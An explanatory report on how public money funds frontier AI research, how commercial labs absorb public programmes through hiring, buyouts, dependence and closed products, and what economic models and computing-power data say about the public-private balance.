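# Public Funding and Commercial Laboratories in Frontier AI Research, and How Public Programmes Are Absorbed

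## How public money reaches AI research, and what absorption means

Frontier AI research is research that builds, or needs access to, the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments pay for part of it through grants, institutes, shared computers, agencies and contracts. Commercial labs, companies or company divisions that develop such models with private capital, spend far more and build nearly all of the models. A public programme is a research effort that a government or public body began and at least partly pays for, whoever carries it out. Public programmes trained many of the people commercial labs rely on, and the two now compete for the same researchers and often work on the same problems.

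Private institutions supported AI research before government did. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which most histories treat as the start of the field, and Bell Laboratories and IBM employed two of its four organisers. Government funding followed after 1962, when the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) set up an office for information processing. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA supplied most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, at first mainly to MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford. For ten or fifteen years, researchers there felt largely free of pressure to produce quick applications. The National Academies put the federal share of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering at roughly 70 percent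 from 1976 on. In Canada, the federally funded non-profit CIFAR began to support AI in 1983, according to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* One of its programmes drew in Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind today's models (CIFAR, 2024).

Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine learning models than companies did, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). The cost of building models then rose. Google spent less than $1,000 on its first transformer model in 2017 and almost $200 million on the computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. In 2025, industry produced 87 notable models and academia produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

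### Six forms of public funding

Public money reaches researchers in six main forms, which differ in who chooses the research, who employs the researchers and who owns the results. Practice varies between countries and contracts, so the table gives the usual arrangement.

| Form | Who decides | Who employs the researchers | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Researchers propose, the funder selects | Usually a university | Usually the university, with a licence for the government |
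| Standing institute | Its board and directors, within the terms of the core grant | The institute or its partner universities | The institute or its partners, by agreement |
| ARPA-style agency | A programme director on a fixed term, with the chief executive's approval | Universities, firms and non-profits that win awards | Usually the award holder, on terms agreed with the agency |
| Shared computing | A panel allots machine time, users choose the questions | The users' own institutions | The users or their institutions |
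| Contract or subsidy to a company | Government sets the deliverables or conditions, the company decides how to meet them | The company | Usually the company, subject to the contract |
| Joint programme | Government and companies together | Either side, or a new institute | Whoever the agreement names |

Researchers applying for a project grant propose their own questions, and the funder chooses which to support. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research across the sciences, programme officers collect opinions from outside experts with no conflict of interest and make a recommendation. A division director, also a career civil servant, generally makes the decision. *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025) describes this procedure and a recent order that changes it.

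Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or business that makes an invention with federal money may keep title to it, and the government keeps a royalty-free licence for its own purposes. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers inventions that recipients disclosed to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Recipients kept title to about 56 percent of them and declined title to 21 percent, mostly because they saw little commercial potential. Agencies can in some circumstances make an owner license an invention to a third party, a power known as march-in rights, but GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that no agency has ever used it. Companies that take exclusive licences from universities have therefore had little reason to worry about this power.

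A standing institute has its own staff and a core grant that outlasts any one project, so it can drop a line of work without losing its income. The UK's Alan Turing Institute, which began in 2015 with data science and added AI in 2017, is an example. It keeps this freedom as long as the funder renews the core grant.

ARPA-style agencies let individuals choose which research to fund. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) describes how the British version, ARIA, does this. Programme directors serve for three to five years. Each publishes a thesis about a neglected opportunity, takes comments on it, and then picks a portfolio of projects to test it. The chief executive approves the programme and its budget. Directors review every project each quarter, and one decided within six months to close two. An outside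 committee that monitors ARIA's climate cooling programme may publish its concerns at any time, but it cannot stop a project; Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, did not want decisions made by committee. The researchers work for universities, start-ups or hospitals.

Public programmes that fund shared computing provide compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, but leave salaries to others. Public money has paid for compute since the field began. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw programmed the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, largely on a computer funded by the Air Force. The funder need not run the machines itself. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* states that the foundation operates no laboratories but supports national research centres and user facilities.

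Contracts and subsidies place the research inside a company. DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, announced in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years, committed some 60 percent of its funds to industry. It had three target military applications: a pilot's assistant, a self-driving land vehicle and a battle management system for aircraft. A current British scheme also pays companies directly. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced its first two winners on 2 December 2026.

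In a joint programme, companies and government both contribute. BBC's *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion* described large technology firms, Canadian corporations and government all putting money into the country's AI research around the time Toronto's Vector Institute opened. Some company support in joint programmes may be in kind, meaning chips, cloud credits, model access or staff time instead of cash. The difference matters for independence because a programme can spend cash on any company's chips but can use cloud credits only on the donor's machines.

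### Five routes of absorption

Absorption happens when commercial labs gain control of a public programme's people, agenda, essential inputs or results. The programme then loses some or all of its independent direction, meaning its power to choose and change its own research questions, and to finish work on them, without a company's consent. There are five routes to absorption, and a programme may follow several at once.

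Companies can hire staff away from public programmes. The new employer gets skills from years of training that the public funder paid for, along with much unwritten knowledge. Early members of the CIFAR programme include a later president of Samsung Electronics, a vice president at Qualcomm and a director of AI research at Apple. CIFAR says many early members are still its fellows, so changing employers does not always end their connection to CIFAR.

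When a start-up carries on publicly funded work, a lab can take over its staff, code and patents by buying the company. A deal counts as absorption only if the buyer gains control. The disk-drive maker Seagate once bought 25 percent of Dragon Systems, a speech recognition company with roots in DARPA research. A minority stake like that can finance a company without giving the investor control of its agenda.

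Companies may also solve the problem first. The programme must then either finish work that no longer has a purpose or find a question that companies aren't pursuing, even though nobody has left and nothing has changed hands. Something like this happened to the makers of specialised computers for LISP, the main programming language of early AI. In the 1980s they built a market with close ties to the Strategic Computing Program, but it collapsed after general-purpose workstations, especially those of Sun Microsystems, undermined it. This route fits the definition of absorption least well, because the company that solves the problem first may not know that the programme exists.

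Dependence on company inputs is slower and harder to see. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so outsiders need the developer's help to study how such a model came to behave as it does. Some public work cannot avoid this dependence. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It can do so only while developers provide them. If a supplier changes the terms, a dependent programme may be unable to finish a study even if it keeps its staff and budget.

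Finally, companies can build the results into closed products. NASA sponsored work at Stanford on models of what pilots and flight engineers need to see. Researchers who had worked on these models later helped build Lumiere, the Microsoft project behind the "office assistant" in Office 97. The National Research Council observed in 1999 that most of the big commercial successes of AI research were hidden inside larger software systems. In such cases the original papers stay public, but the company usually keeps its later improvements private.

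### Telling absorption from intended transfer

None of these events proves that anything went wrong, because governments often pay for research so that companies will use it. The Bayh-Dole Act aims to promote commercial use, and one of the Strategic Computing Program's four goals was to transfer university work to the defence industry. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* defends public funding on the grounds that government seeds early ideas, companies turn them into products, and each kind of spending makes the other more useful. ARIA goes furthest, with its chair, Matt Clifford, telling the Commons committee that if a programme still depends on ARIA after three to five years, "then that is a failure".

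So a count of departures, licences or buyouts cannot by itself separate a success from a loss. Four questions do better.

1. Who sets the agenda afterwards? If the public team or funder can still take up a question that no company cares about, the programme has kept the thing that matters most.
2. Who keeps the capacity to continue? Formal freedom is worth little to a group that has lost its senior people or cannot get enough compute to run the next experiment.
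3. Who can use the results? A method that anyone can read and rebuild has spread, even if one company earns most of the money from it. A method that survives only inside one company's product has not.
4. What would have happened otherwise? The company might have hired the same person from somewhere else, or found the same method a year later. And without the company, the public work might simply have stopped.

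The last question is much the hardest, since nobody observes the alternative.

Speech recognition is a useful test case. In 1971 DARPA began a programme at $3 million a year, with large groups at universities, research institutes and companies. It ended the programme after five years amid a dispute over how to judge the tests. By then, James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon, had joined IBM, which continued work in the field. Up to that point, public research appears to have passed to a company through researchers who moved there.

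But DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, and Carnegie Mellon and several other members of the first programme were still able to take part. Dragon Systems, which the Bakers founded in 1982 after leaving IBM, won DARPA contracts from 1986. The research agenda stayed largely public because DARPA and the national standards bureau led the design of the annual tests. Participants, including AT&T and Cambridge University, quickly adopted the techniques that did best on them, and companies built those techniques into products.

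Companies would probably have made some progress in speech recognition without public funding, since Bell Laboratories was working on the recognition of spoken digits in the 1950s and IBM kept investing after DARPA ended its first programme. But the National Research Council traces the leading commercial program of the late 1990s directly to the Carnegie Mellon work. On balance, this was a case of transfer from public research to industry, though the shared tests may have narrowed the range of approaches that researchers tried.

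### Losing direction to the government funder

A government funder can also take over a programme's agenda, evidently even without cutting its budget. In 1969 the Mansfield Amendment confined the US Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's research council. After his survey and a similar American review, DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt institutes such as SRI that had committed to the subject. DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell in these years, according to the National Research Council, but the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew.

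In 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health ended thousands of grants on the grounds that they did not fit agency priorities. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) found from federal records that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had initiated terminations at NSF and that the White House had also flagged awards to cut. An executive order of August 2025 gave political appointees the final say over new grants. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported that in November 2026 NSF backed away from a plan to follow a proposal from the White House budget office (OMB) with aims similar to the order's.

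In July 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute and made further government investment depend on a turn towards defence, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. In the letter, quoted in Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, he acknowledged the institute's independence and in the same sentence pointed to its "reliance on public funding". *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from the institute's public funder, UKRI, then called for a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that by 30 November 2026 an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory.

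These cases are not absorption, because no company gained control in any of them. They do make absorption harder to identify, because the outward signs can be much the same. At the end of 2024, 93 of the Turing Institute's staff signed a letter expressing lack of confidence in its leaders, and by April 2025 the institute planned to carry forward only 22 of its 104 projects. Anyone who left it for a commercial lab in 2025 may have had reasons to leave other than a company's offer.

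## What economic theory predicts about public and private research

Economists usually justify public research funding by pointing to spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. A later theory starts from who decides what a researcher works on, and explains more clearly when research should move from universities to companies. Some economists have also long worried that public money mostly raises researchers' pay. Economists developed these ideas with fields such as drugs, farming and aircraft in mind, so the ideas need some adjustment to fit frontier AI.

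### Spillovers and secrecy

Richard Nelson set out the spillover argument in 1959. A company bears the full cost of its research but collects only part of the benefit, because customers, competitors and later researchers get the rest. It will therefore turn down some projects whose benefits to society would far exceed their cost. This problem is greatest for basic research. As Nelson wrote in his later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, such research makes other inventions possible, often many, but nobody can predict which. A company that pays for it cannot know whether those inventions will fall in its own line of business.

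Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that knowledge is hard to sell and research is hard to insure. Buyers cannot judge an idea's worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Anyone who does buy it can copy it cheaply and compete with the seller. Patents help only in part, because using an idea reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Research is also risky, and inventors cannot fully insure themselves because a policy that paid out on failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. A large company with many small projects can insure itself, though imperfectly.

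Arrow also argued that the better a company protects its discovery, the fewer people benefit from it. An idea costs the same to discover whether one firm uses it or a thousand do, so any charge above the cost of passing it on keeps away some people who would benefit. He concluded that a government or another non-profit body would have to finance part of research.

AI companies have changed the balance between underinvestment in research and underuse of its results. They withhold the training code of most notable models, which lets them keep more of the return from their research. A company that sells a general-purpose model can also profit from an improvement across thousands of uses it never foresaw, which weakens Nelson's point about unpredictable applications. On Arrow's reasoning, such companies should invest more in basic research than companies in his day did. But secrecy also worsens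 the underuse, because other groups must repeat the work or do without it.

The case for public funding changes under these conditions but does not disappear. Gans and Murray, in *Funding Scientific Knowledge*, distinguish the old argument about a "funding gap" from a newer one about how different institutions disclose what they learn. For AI, the disclosure argument now looks stronger. The best-informed company learns nothing when a public programme reproduces a secret method and publishes it, but the publication may be very valuable to everyone else.

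Companies would leave some research unfunded even if they could keep all the results secret. A company has little reason to pay for a test that will most likely delay its own product. Arrow's analysis of monopoly adds that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an outsider might, because the monopolist already earns some of the profit. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year and an invention would raise this to 100. The monopolist would gain 40 by inventing it, while an outsider who could license it to a competitive industry might gain the full 100. This applies only loosely to frontier AI, where several companies compete and each expects the others to go ahead. It applies more strongly to ideas that would make all large models less valuable, such as a way to get the same performance from far less computing.

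None of this determines who should do the research. A government convinced by Arrow's argument could pay companies to do more basic research and publish the results.

### Freedom and focus: the Aghion-Dewatripont-Stein model

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, tried to explain why universities should do some research even if spillovers are not a problem. They assumed that a company can buy exclusive rights to an idea at any point in its development. In their model, a university differs from a company in that it can promise researchers control over their own work.

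In the model, a line of research is a series of stages that yields a product worth V if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a researcher can follow a practical path, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative path, which does not advance the line. Researchers learn which path they prefer only after seeing the results of the previous stage, and they prefer the practical one with probability α.

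An academic takes the path they prefer and accepts a wage of R, the amount they could earn in another profession. The stage then succeeds with probability αp. A company orders its researchers onto the practical path, which raises the probability of success to p. Researchers who have to take the path they like less suffer a loss worth z. They expect this to happen with probability 1 − α, so they ask the company for a wage of R + (1 − α)z. The company cannot avoid paying this premium by promising freedom, because once it has hired researchers it gains by directing them.

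Let Π be the value of getting through to the next stage. The expected values of the current stage are then:

- in academia, αpΠ − R
- in a company, pΠ − R − (1 − α)z

The company does better when (1 − α)pΠ > (1 − α)z, which simplifies to Π > z/p. The preference probability α cancels because orders change what the researcher does, and do harm, only when the researcher would have chosen the other path.

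Working backwards from the final product shows where the research should move, because the value of each stage depends on the stages after it. If p = α = 0.5 and, in any unit of money, R = 0.1 and z = 1, then the academic wage is 0.1, the company wage is 0.6, and the threshold z/p is 2. For a final product worth 20, the stages have the following values.

| Stage, counting back from the product | Value of getting through it (Π) | Worth in academia | Worth in a company | Better place |
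|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 | 4.900 | 9.400 | Company |
| Second from last | 9.400 | 2.250 | 4.100 | Company |
| Third from last | 4.100 | 0.925 | 1.450 | Company |
| Fourth from last | 1.450 | 0.263 | 0.125 | Academia |
| Fifth from last | 0.263 | −0.034 | −0.469 | Neither |

So the last three stages belong in a company and the one before them in academia. If the product is worth 200, Π stays above 2 for the last six stages, and only the seventh from last belongs in academia. A more valuable product moves the handover earlier in the research. A four-stage research line should start at a university if the product is worth 20, but should be done entirely in a company if it is worth 200.

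This part of the model applies most directly to AI. If companies expect far larger profits from AI than they did twenty years ago, the model predicts that they will move into research that once looked too remote from any product. This could be efficient, and would not by itself show that anyone had mismanaged the public programmes.

A larger prize also makes longer lines of research worth starting. A seven-stage line is worthless to everyone if the prize is 20, but worth starting in academia if the prize is 200. Academia can therefore keep a share of research as the prize grows, provided that researchers can find questions still further from a product. Aghion and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently long line is never viable entirely inside companies, and that it is never best for research to go to a company first and to academia afterwards, even if some stages are much harder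 than others.

### When a company takes over too early

A company will buy an idea whenever it expects a profit, even if academia is still the better place to develop it. In the table, the fourth stage from last is worth 0.125 to a company, so a company would bid for it, but the stage is worth more than twice as much in academia. A university office that sells to the first bidder would lose 0.138 in value. The sale would raise the stage's chance of success from 25 to 50 percent, but the extra pay would cost more than the improvement is worth.

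In a fuller version of the model, several researchers can work on a stage independently. An early sale can then also reduce the chance of success, because the company has to pay more for each researcher and so hires fewer. In the paper's example, which has eight stages and a product worth 100, the best arrangement leaves the first three stages in academia, and all eight stages succeed with a probability of 7.8 percent. If companies take over after the first stage, this falls to 4.4 percent, and the expected value drops from 2.08 to 0.06. The example exaggerates the contrast, because it sets academic wages at zero and so lets universities put an unlimited number of people on a stage. Still, it closely describes a harmful form of absorption, in which research passes to a willing buyer when it would have done better staying in academia.

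The loss is larger still if the alternative path is useful, because researchers who leave the main line sometimes start a new one. Let b be the expected value of the new lines a detour would start. The company is then the better place only when pΠ > z + b. With b = 1.2 in the example above, the threshold rises from 2 to 4.4, and a line with a product worth 20 should stay in academia for one more stage. A company would ignore b, because the new lines are too far from a product to be profitable at company wages.

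*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) looked for this pattern in research with genetically engineered mice. DuPont held the patent on one technique, Cre-lox, and at first restricted how academics could use it. In the late 1990s, an agreement with the US National Institutes of Health loosened the restrictions. The study compared Cre-lox with Knock-out, a similar technique that academics had been able to use freely all along. After the agreement, the annual number of public-sector publications building on Cre-lox mice rose 47 percent relative to the Knock-out comparison. The growth came from papers with keywords that had not appeared in earlier work on the same mice.

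This is good evidence that access to a company's tool widens what public researchers study. It is weaker evidence about freedom of choice, because the agreement changed the researchers' access but not their employers. The study also found that company patents surged and then declined while academic papers continued to appear, as the model predicts. But companies publish little of their work, and some of the decline may reflect pending applications, because the data covered only patents granted by December 2009.

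### Do scientists accept less pay for freedom?

The model depends on the wage gap. The main evidence for this gap is a 2004 study by Scott Stern of new biology PhDs who had more than one job offer. Stern compared offers made to the same person, which removes differences in ability that would otherwise hide the effect. Jobs that let scientists pursue some of their own research, or encouraged them to publish, paid substantially less. Aghion and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary.

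They suspect that the true value of freedom is higher, because the method covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job, which excludes anyone who would refuse to work for a company. They also note that a company that wants to direct the work must pay supervisors as well as researchers.

The result may not carry over to AI. An academic biologist can usually do the experiments that the department's equipment allows, but a researcher who wants to study how the largest models learn may find the necessary resources only at a company. That researcher may have more practical freedom there, even with a manager, and so would not need higher pay to leave academia and might even accept a pay cut.

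Companies can also give researchers some freedom. When the paper appeared, Google and 3M reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. Aghion and colleagues model this by assuming that managers must make an effort to understand a project before they can direct it. That effort is worth more when a project is close to yielding a valuable product, so companies should leave early work fairly free and tighten control later. Researchers who join a commercial lab for its freedom may therefore lose it as their work succeeds.

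### Adding compute

The 2008 model includes wages but not equipment, though compute can enter it through the chance of success. If company researchers still succeed half the time on the practical path, but academics with little compute succeed only a quarter of the time, the threshold becomes (1 − α)z / (p₁ − αp₂), where p₁ is the company researchers' chance of success and p₂ is the academics'. With the earlier numbers, the threshold falls from 2 to about 1.33.

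That small change removes academia from the example. The fourth stage from last, previously worth 0.263 in academia, is now worth only 0.081 there but still 0.125 in a company. Nobody would find a fifth stage worthwhile. Academia also drops out when the product is worth 200, and the company takes all seven stages.

These figures leave out the cost of the company's extra compute. If it costs 0.25 per stage, the threshold returns to 2 and the fourth stage goes back to academia. So the advantage depends on whether compute adds more to the results than it costs, which will differ between kinds of research. Training a new frontier model needs a great deal of compute, while a proof about learning algorithms may need almost none, in which case the original economic model applies unchanged.

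Plentiful compute also affects pay. If a researcher gets more done in a year with ten times the chips, a company that has those chips can afford to offer that person more than a university can, regardless of what either thinks about research freedom. A government that wants to keep researchers could pay for compute instead of matching salaries. Arrow made a similar suggestion in 1962. He thought individual talent mattered more than the firm, and that funders could contract directly with a much wider range of people if researchers could rent the equipment they needed.

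High pay outside research is a separate problem for academia, which can take on earlier stages than a company only if αz is greater than R. In the example, αz is 0.5 and R is 0.1, so the condition is easily met. But many AI researchers could earn a good living as software engineers. If R rose to 0.5 while the value they place on freedom stayed the same, academia would completely lose its advantage in early research.

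### Public money where researchers are scarce

Salaries make up most research spending. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that when the number of scientists responds slowly to pay, a government that spends more on research pays higher wages for much the same scientists. Companies without public funding must also pay those wages, so they can fund less research with the same budget. This is crowding out, in which public spending displaces private research or only makes it more expensive. Goolsbee estimated that conventional studies may overstate the effectiveness of research policy by 30 to 50 percent because they ignore the effect on wages.

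*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) uses US patent data from 1970 to 2019 to measure how inventors respond to rewards. When the average market value of patents in a field rose by 1 percent, the number of inventors applying for patents in it rose by only 0.14 percent. The increase was 0.17 percent up to 1995 and 0.07 percent after that, possibly because research has become more specialised. If inventors responded to salaries as they do to patent values, a 10 percent increase in spending on researchers in a field would raise their pay by almost 9 percent and their number by just over 1 percent. This assumption is rough, and the study is not about AI.

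The effect also runs from companies to public programmes. When commercial labs spend more, they push up researchers' wages, so a university with a fixed budget can afford fewer researchers even if no company has approached its staff. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that established companies sometimes hire researchers partly to make them too expensive for newcomers. In their model, this defensive hiring is most attractive when innovations are small, newcomers are inefficient at research and entry is costly. Frontier AI clearly has high entry costs, but its innovations have not been small. A company also has less reason to hire defensively against a public programme that sells nothing than against a rival, though the programme would still have to pay the higher wages.

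Public research can also draw in private research, which economists call crowding in. A published method may make a company's next project cheaper or more likely to succeed, and the company then spends more. Whether this outweighs the effect on wages depends on the field and on how the government spends the money. David, Hall and Toole (1999) surveyed the evidence on whether public research spending replaces or complements private spending and found it ambivalent.

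The most important reply to the scarcity argument is that public research trains people. Arrow called the link between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident", and a grant that supports doctoral students increases the supply of researchers as well as the demand. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that research subsidies will disappoint unless the education system can produce more scientists in response. On this view, it is a mistake to raise project funding without adding training places. However, training takes years, and if most graduates join companies, the public funder will have paid to train researchers it does not keep.

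The argument also weakens over time because higher pay draws more people into research and researchers can move between fields. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that the links between company research spending, new firms and productivity held only for the short-run response of inventors. A permanent public institute should therefore raise wages less per researcher added than a sudden five-year programme of the same annual size.

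A public grant can also be useful even if it only moves a researcher from a company to a university and leaves the total amount of research unchanged. If the company would have kept the results secret and the university publishes them, other people gain knowledge they would not otherwise have had. The research loses the company's focus, but that loss matters least when the work is still far from a product.

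Public spending on salaries bids up researchers' wages. Spending on compute instead bids up chip prices for everyone, unless suppliers can produce more chips.

### What later evidence can test

These theories lead to predictions that data on careers, publications and funding could contradict.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| As companies keep more of the returns, they do more basic research and disclose less | Companies become more secretive but withdraw from basic research |
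| Larger expected profits bring companies into earlier research | Companies stay with late-stage work as the prize grows |
| Academic work explores more varied topics after a breakthrough | Company work is just as varied when the amount of research is the same |
| Compute matters most for researchers whose questions need a lot of it | Researchers leave at similar rates whatever their questions need |
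| New public money raises pay first and researcher numbers later | Numbers rise quickly while pay hardly changes |
| Researchers accept lower pay for control over their work | Equally able people get no higher pay in tightly managed jobs |

Some of these predictions will be hard to test fairly. Companies decide what to publish, so their papers may cover a narrow range of work even when their research is broad. If pay rises after a new public programme starts, the cause may be the same excitement about AI that led the government to start the programme.

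The models leave out some routes of absorption. In the Aghion-Dewatripont-Stein model, a company buys an idea and develops it further, so a company never solves a problem before the public group working on it. The model also omits researchers who keep control of their agenda but rely on a company for chips or model access. The Cre-lox restrictions show how much such dependence can matter.

The model also assumes that academics get the freedom they are promised. Academics who expect the government to intervene, as Britain's did at the Alan Turing Institute, have reason to ask for the same pay premium as company employees. The public programme would then lose the advantage of paying less, without gaining a company's ability to profit from focused work.

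Finally, research in the economic model ends with a product, and the measure of success is that product's value. Much public AI research starts with a finished product, to find out how an AI model behaves or whether it is dangerous. The proof that academia should never follow a company in a line of research doesn't cover this work, which starts a new line. Aghion and colleagues assume that companies cannot sell such new lines back to academia at anything near their full value. But an AI company can publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, and public researchers can then start new lines without buying the rights.

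## What accounts of money and computing power show

The totals people cite to show how far companies outspend governments on AI cover different things. Some cover spending on research, some cover investment in companies, and others cover spending on chips and buildings.

### Research budgets, investment and capital spending

The US federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS. In 2021, a national commission had called for $16 billion by fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the federal figure. Capital spending is larger still. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites plans by Microsoft to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and by Amazon's cloud division to spend more than $100 billion. Both companies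 have since raised their spending.

| Total | What it pays for | Why it is a poor match for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Federal non-defence AI research, $3.3 billion (fiscal 2025) | Mostly researchers and their projects | Leaves out defence |
| US private investment, over $109 billion (2024) | Whatever AI companies need in order to grow | Includes sales, support and computing for customers |
| Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, over $180 billion (plans for 2025) | Chips, buildings and equipment | Covers several years of use, mostly by customers |

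Adding these totals would count some money twice. An investor may fund a start-up, which pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company then uses that income to buy chips.

Most capital spending serves customers. Large technology companies build dozens of AI supercomputers to run models for millions of users as well as to train new ones. They do not publish how much of this capacity their researchers use. If the chips and buildings last four years, the $180 billion comes to $45 billion a year, and 7 percent of that would equal all federal spending on non-defence AI research. So companies very probably spend more on research than the government does, though by much less than the headline totals suggest.

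Other governments' budgets are hard to add to the comparison because they often combine research with industrial support. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power that both researchers and companies could use.

### The 2027 science budget

NSF is the largest federal funder of university research in computer science. For fiscal 2027, President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), $655.2 million of the requested budget would go to AI, less than in fiscal 2025 even though AI is one of the administration's stated priorities. NSF estimated that it would fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent.

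The same request would raise AI spending at the National Institute of Standards and Technology from $56 million to $73 million, while cutting the agency's total spending by more than half. Most of the increase would go to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, bringing the center's total to $27 million. The White House has also pledged $5 billion for AI in science as part of the Genesis Mission (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Much of that money will help scientists use AI in other fields, so only part of it should count as AI research.

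Congress has so far resisted the cut to NSF. The House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion and the Senate's bill provides $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists AI among the fields the money should support. Neither bill is law, and a stopgap measure funds the agencies until 11 December 2026.

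Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025 while the number of new grants fell by about 20 percent. The share of proposals that succeeded fell from 26 to 19 percent. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers questioned the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Kratsios said he was not aware of the details, according to Kovac.

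### Who owns the AI supercomputers

Computing power is a better guide than money to who can build large models. Pilz and colleagues set out to record the world's AI supercomputers and their owners. They included machines that stood on a single campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and, when they began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The threshold therefore rose as the leading machines improved.

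To find candidate machines, the researchers ran Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", covering the start of 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day periods. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing.) A language model extracted names and chip counts from the results, and the researchers checked each machine by hand. They also used company announcements and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. They analysed 470 of the 825 entries, leaving out duplicates, uncertain cases and machines that were only planned.

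| | Companies | Governments and universities |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total performance, 2019 | Under 40% | About 60% |
| Share of total performance, 2025 | About 80% | About 15% |
| Yearly growth of the leading machines | 2.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Largest known machine, March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | El Capitan (Lawrence Livermore), with 22% of Colossus's performance |
| Estimated hardware cost of that machine | $7 billion | $600 million |

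Machines with mixed ownership or substantial government funding make up the rest. The public sector lost its lead even though its best machines nearly doubled in performance every year. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025, Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and coverage varies widely by company. It includes about 43 percent of Meta's capacity, 20 percent of Microsoft's and none of Apple's, along with less than 4 percent of the AI chips that Google designs for its own use. Because coverage is so low, one large addition can visibly change the shares.

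The 15 percent figure probably overstates the public share, however, because governments announce their machines more openly than companies do. If the search found half of all public capacity but only a tenth of private capacity, the true public share would be under 4 percent. The two sectors could be equal only if the search found private capacity at more than five times the rate it found public capacity, which is hard to believe.

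Ownership is also an imperfect measure of what researchers can use. Universities can rent company machines, although Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, is often too expensive for academics. Large government machines serve many sciences, so only part of their capacity goes to AI research. The performance figures are also theoretical maximums, and poor networking or immature software can make a machine much less useful for training than one would expect from its chip count.

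The data end in March 2025. If the researchers' trends continued from Colossus, the leading machine of June 2026 would have the performance of about 500,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that became widespread in 2023, and its hardware would cost $14 billion.

Computing power is also unevenly distributed between countries. As of March 2025, the machines in the dataset located in the United States had the combined performance of 850,000 H100s, those in China 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000. A European government that wants to support frontier research therefore has few large machines at home to rent, whether public or private.

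### What university researchers can use

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic AI researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Allen and Taufer were still relying on these figures in November 2026. The survey was small, and researchers who feel short of computing power may have been more likely to respond.

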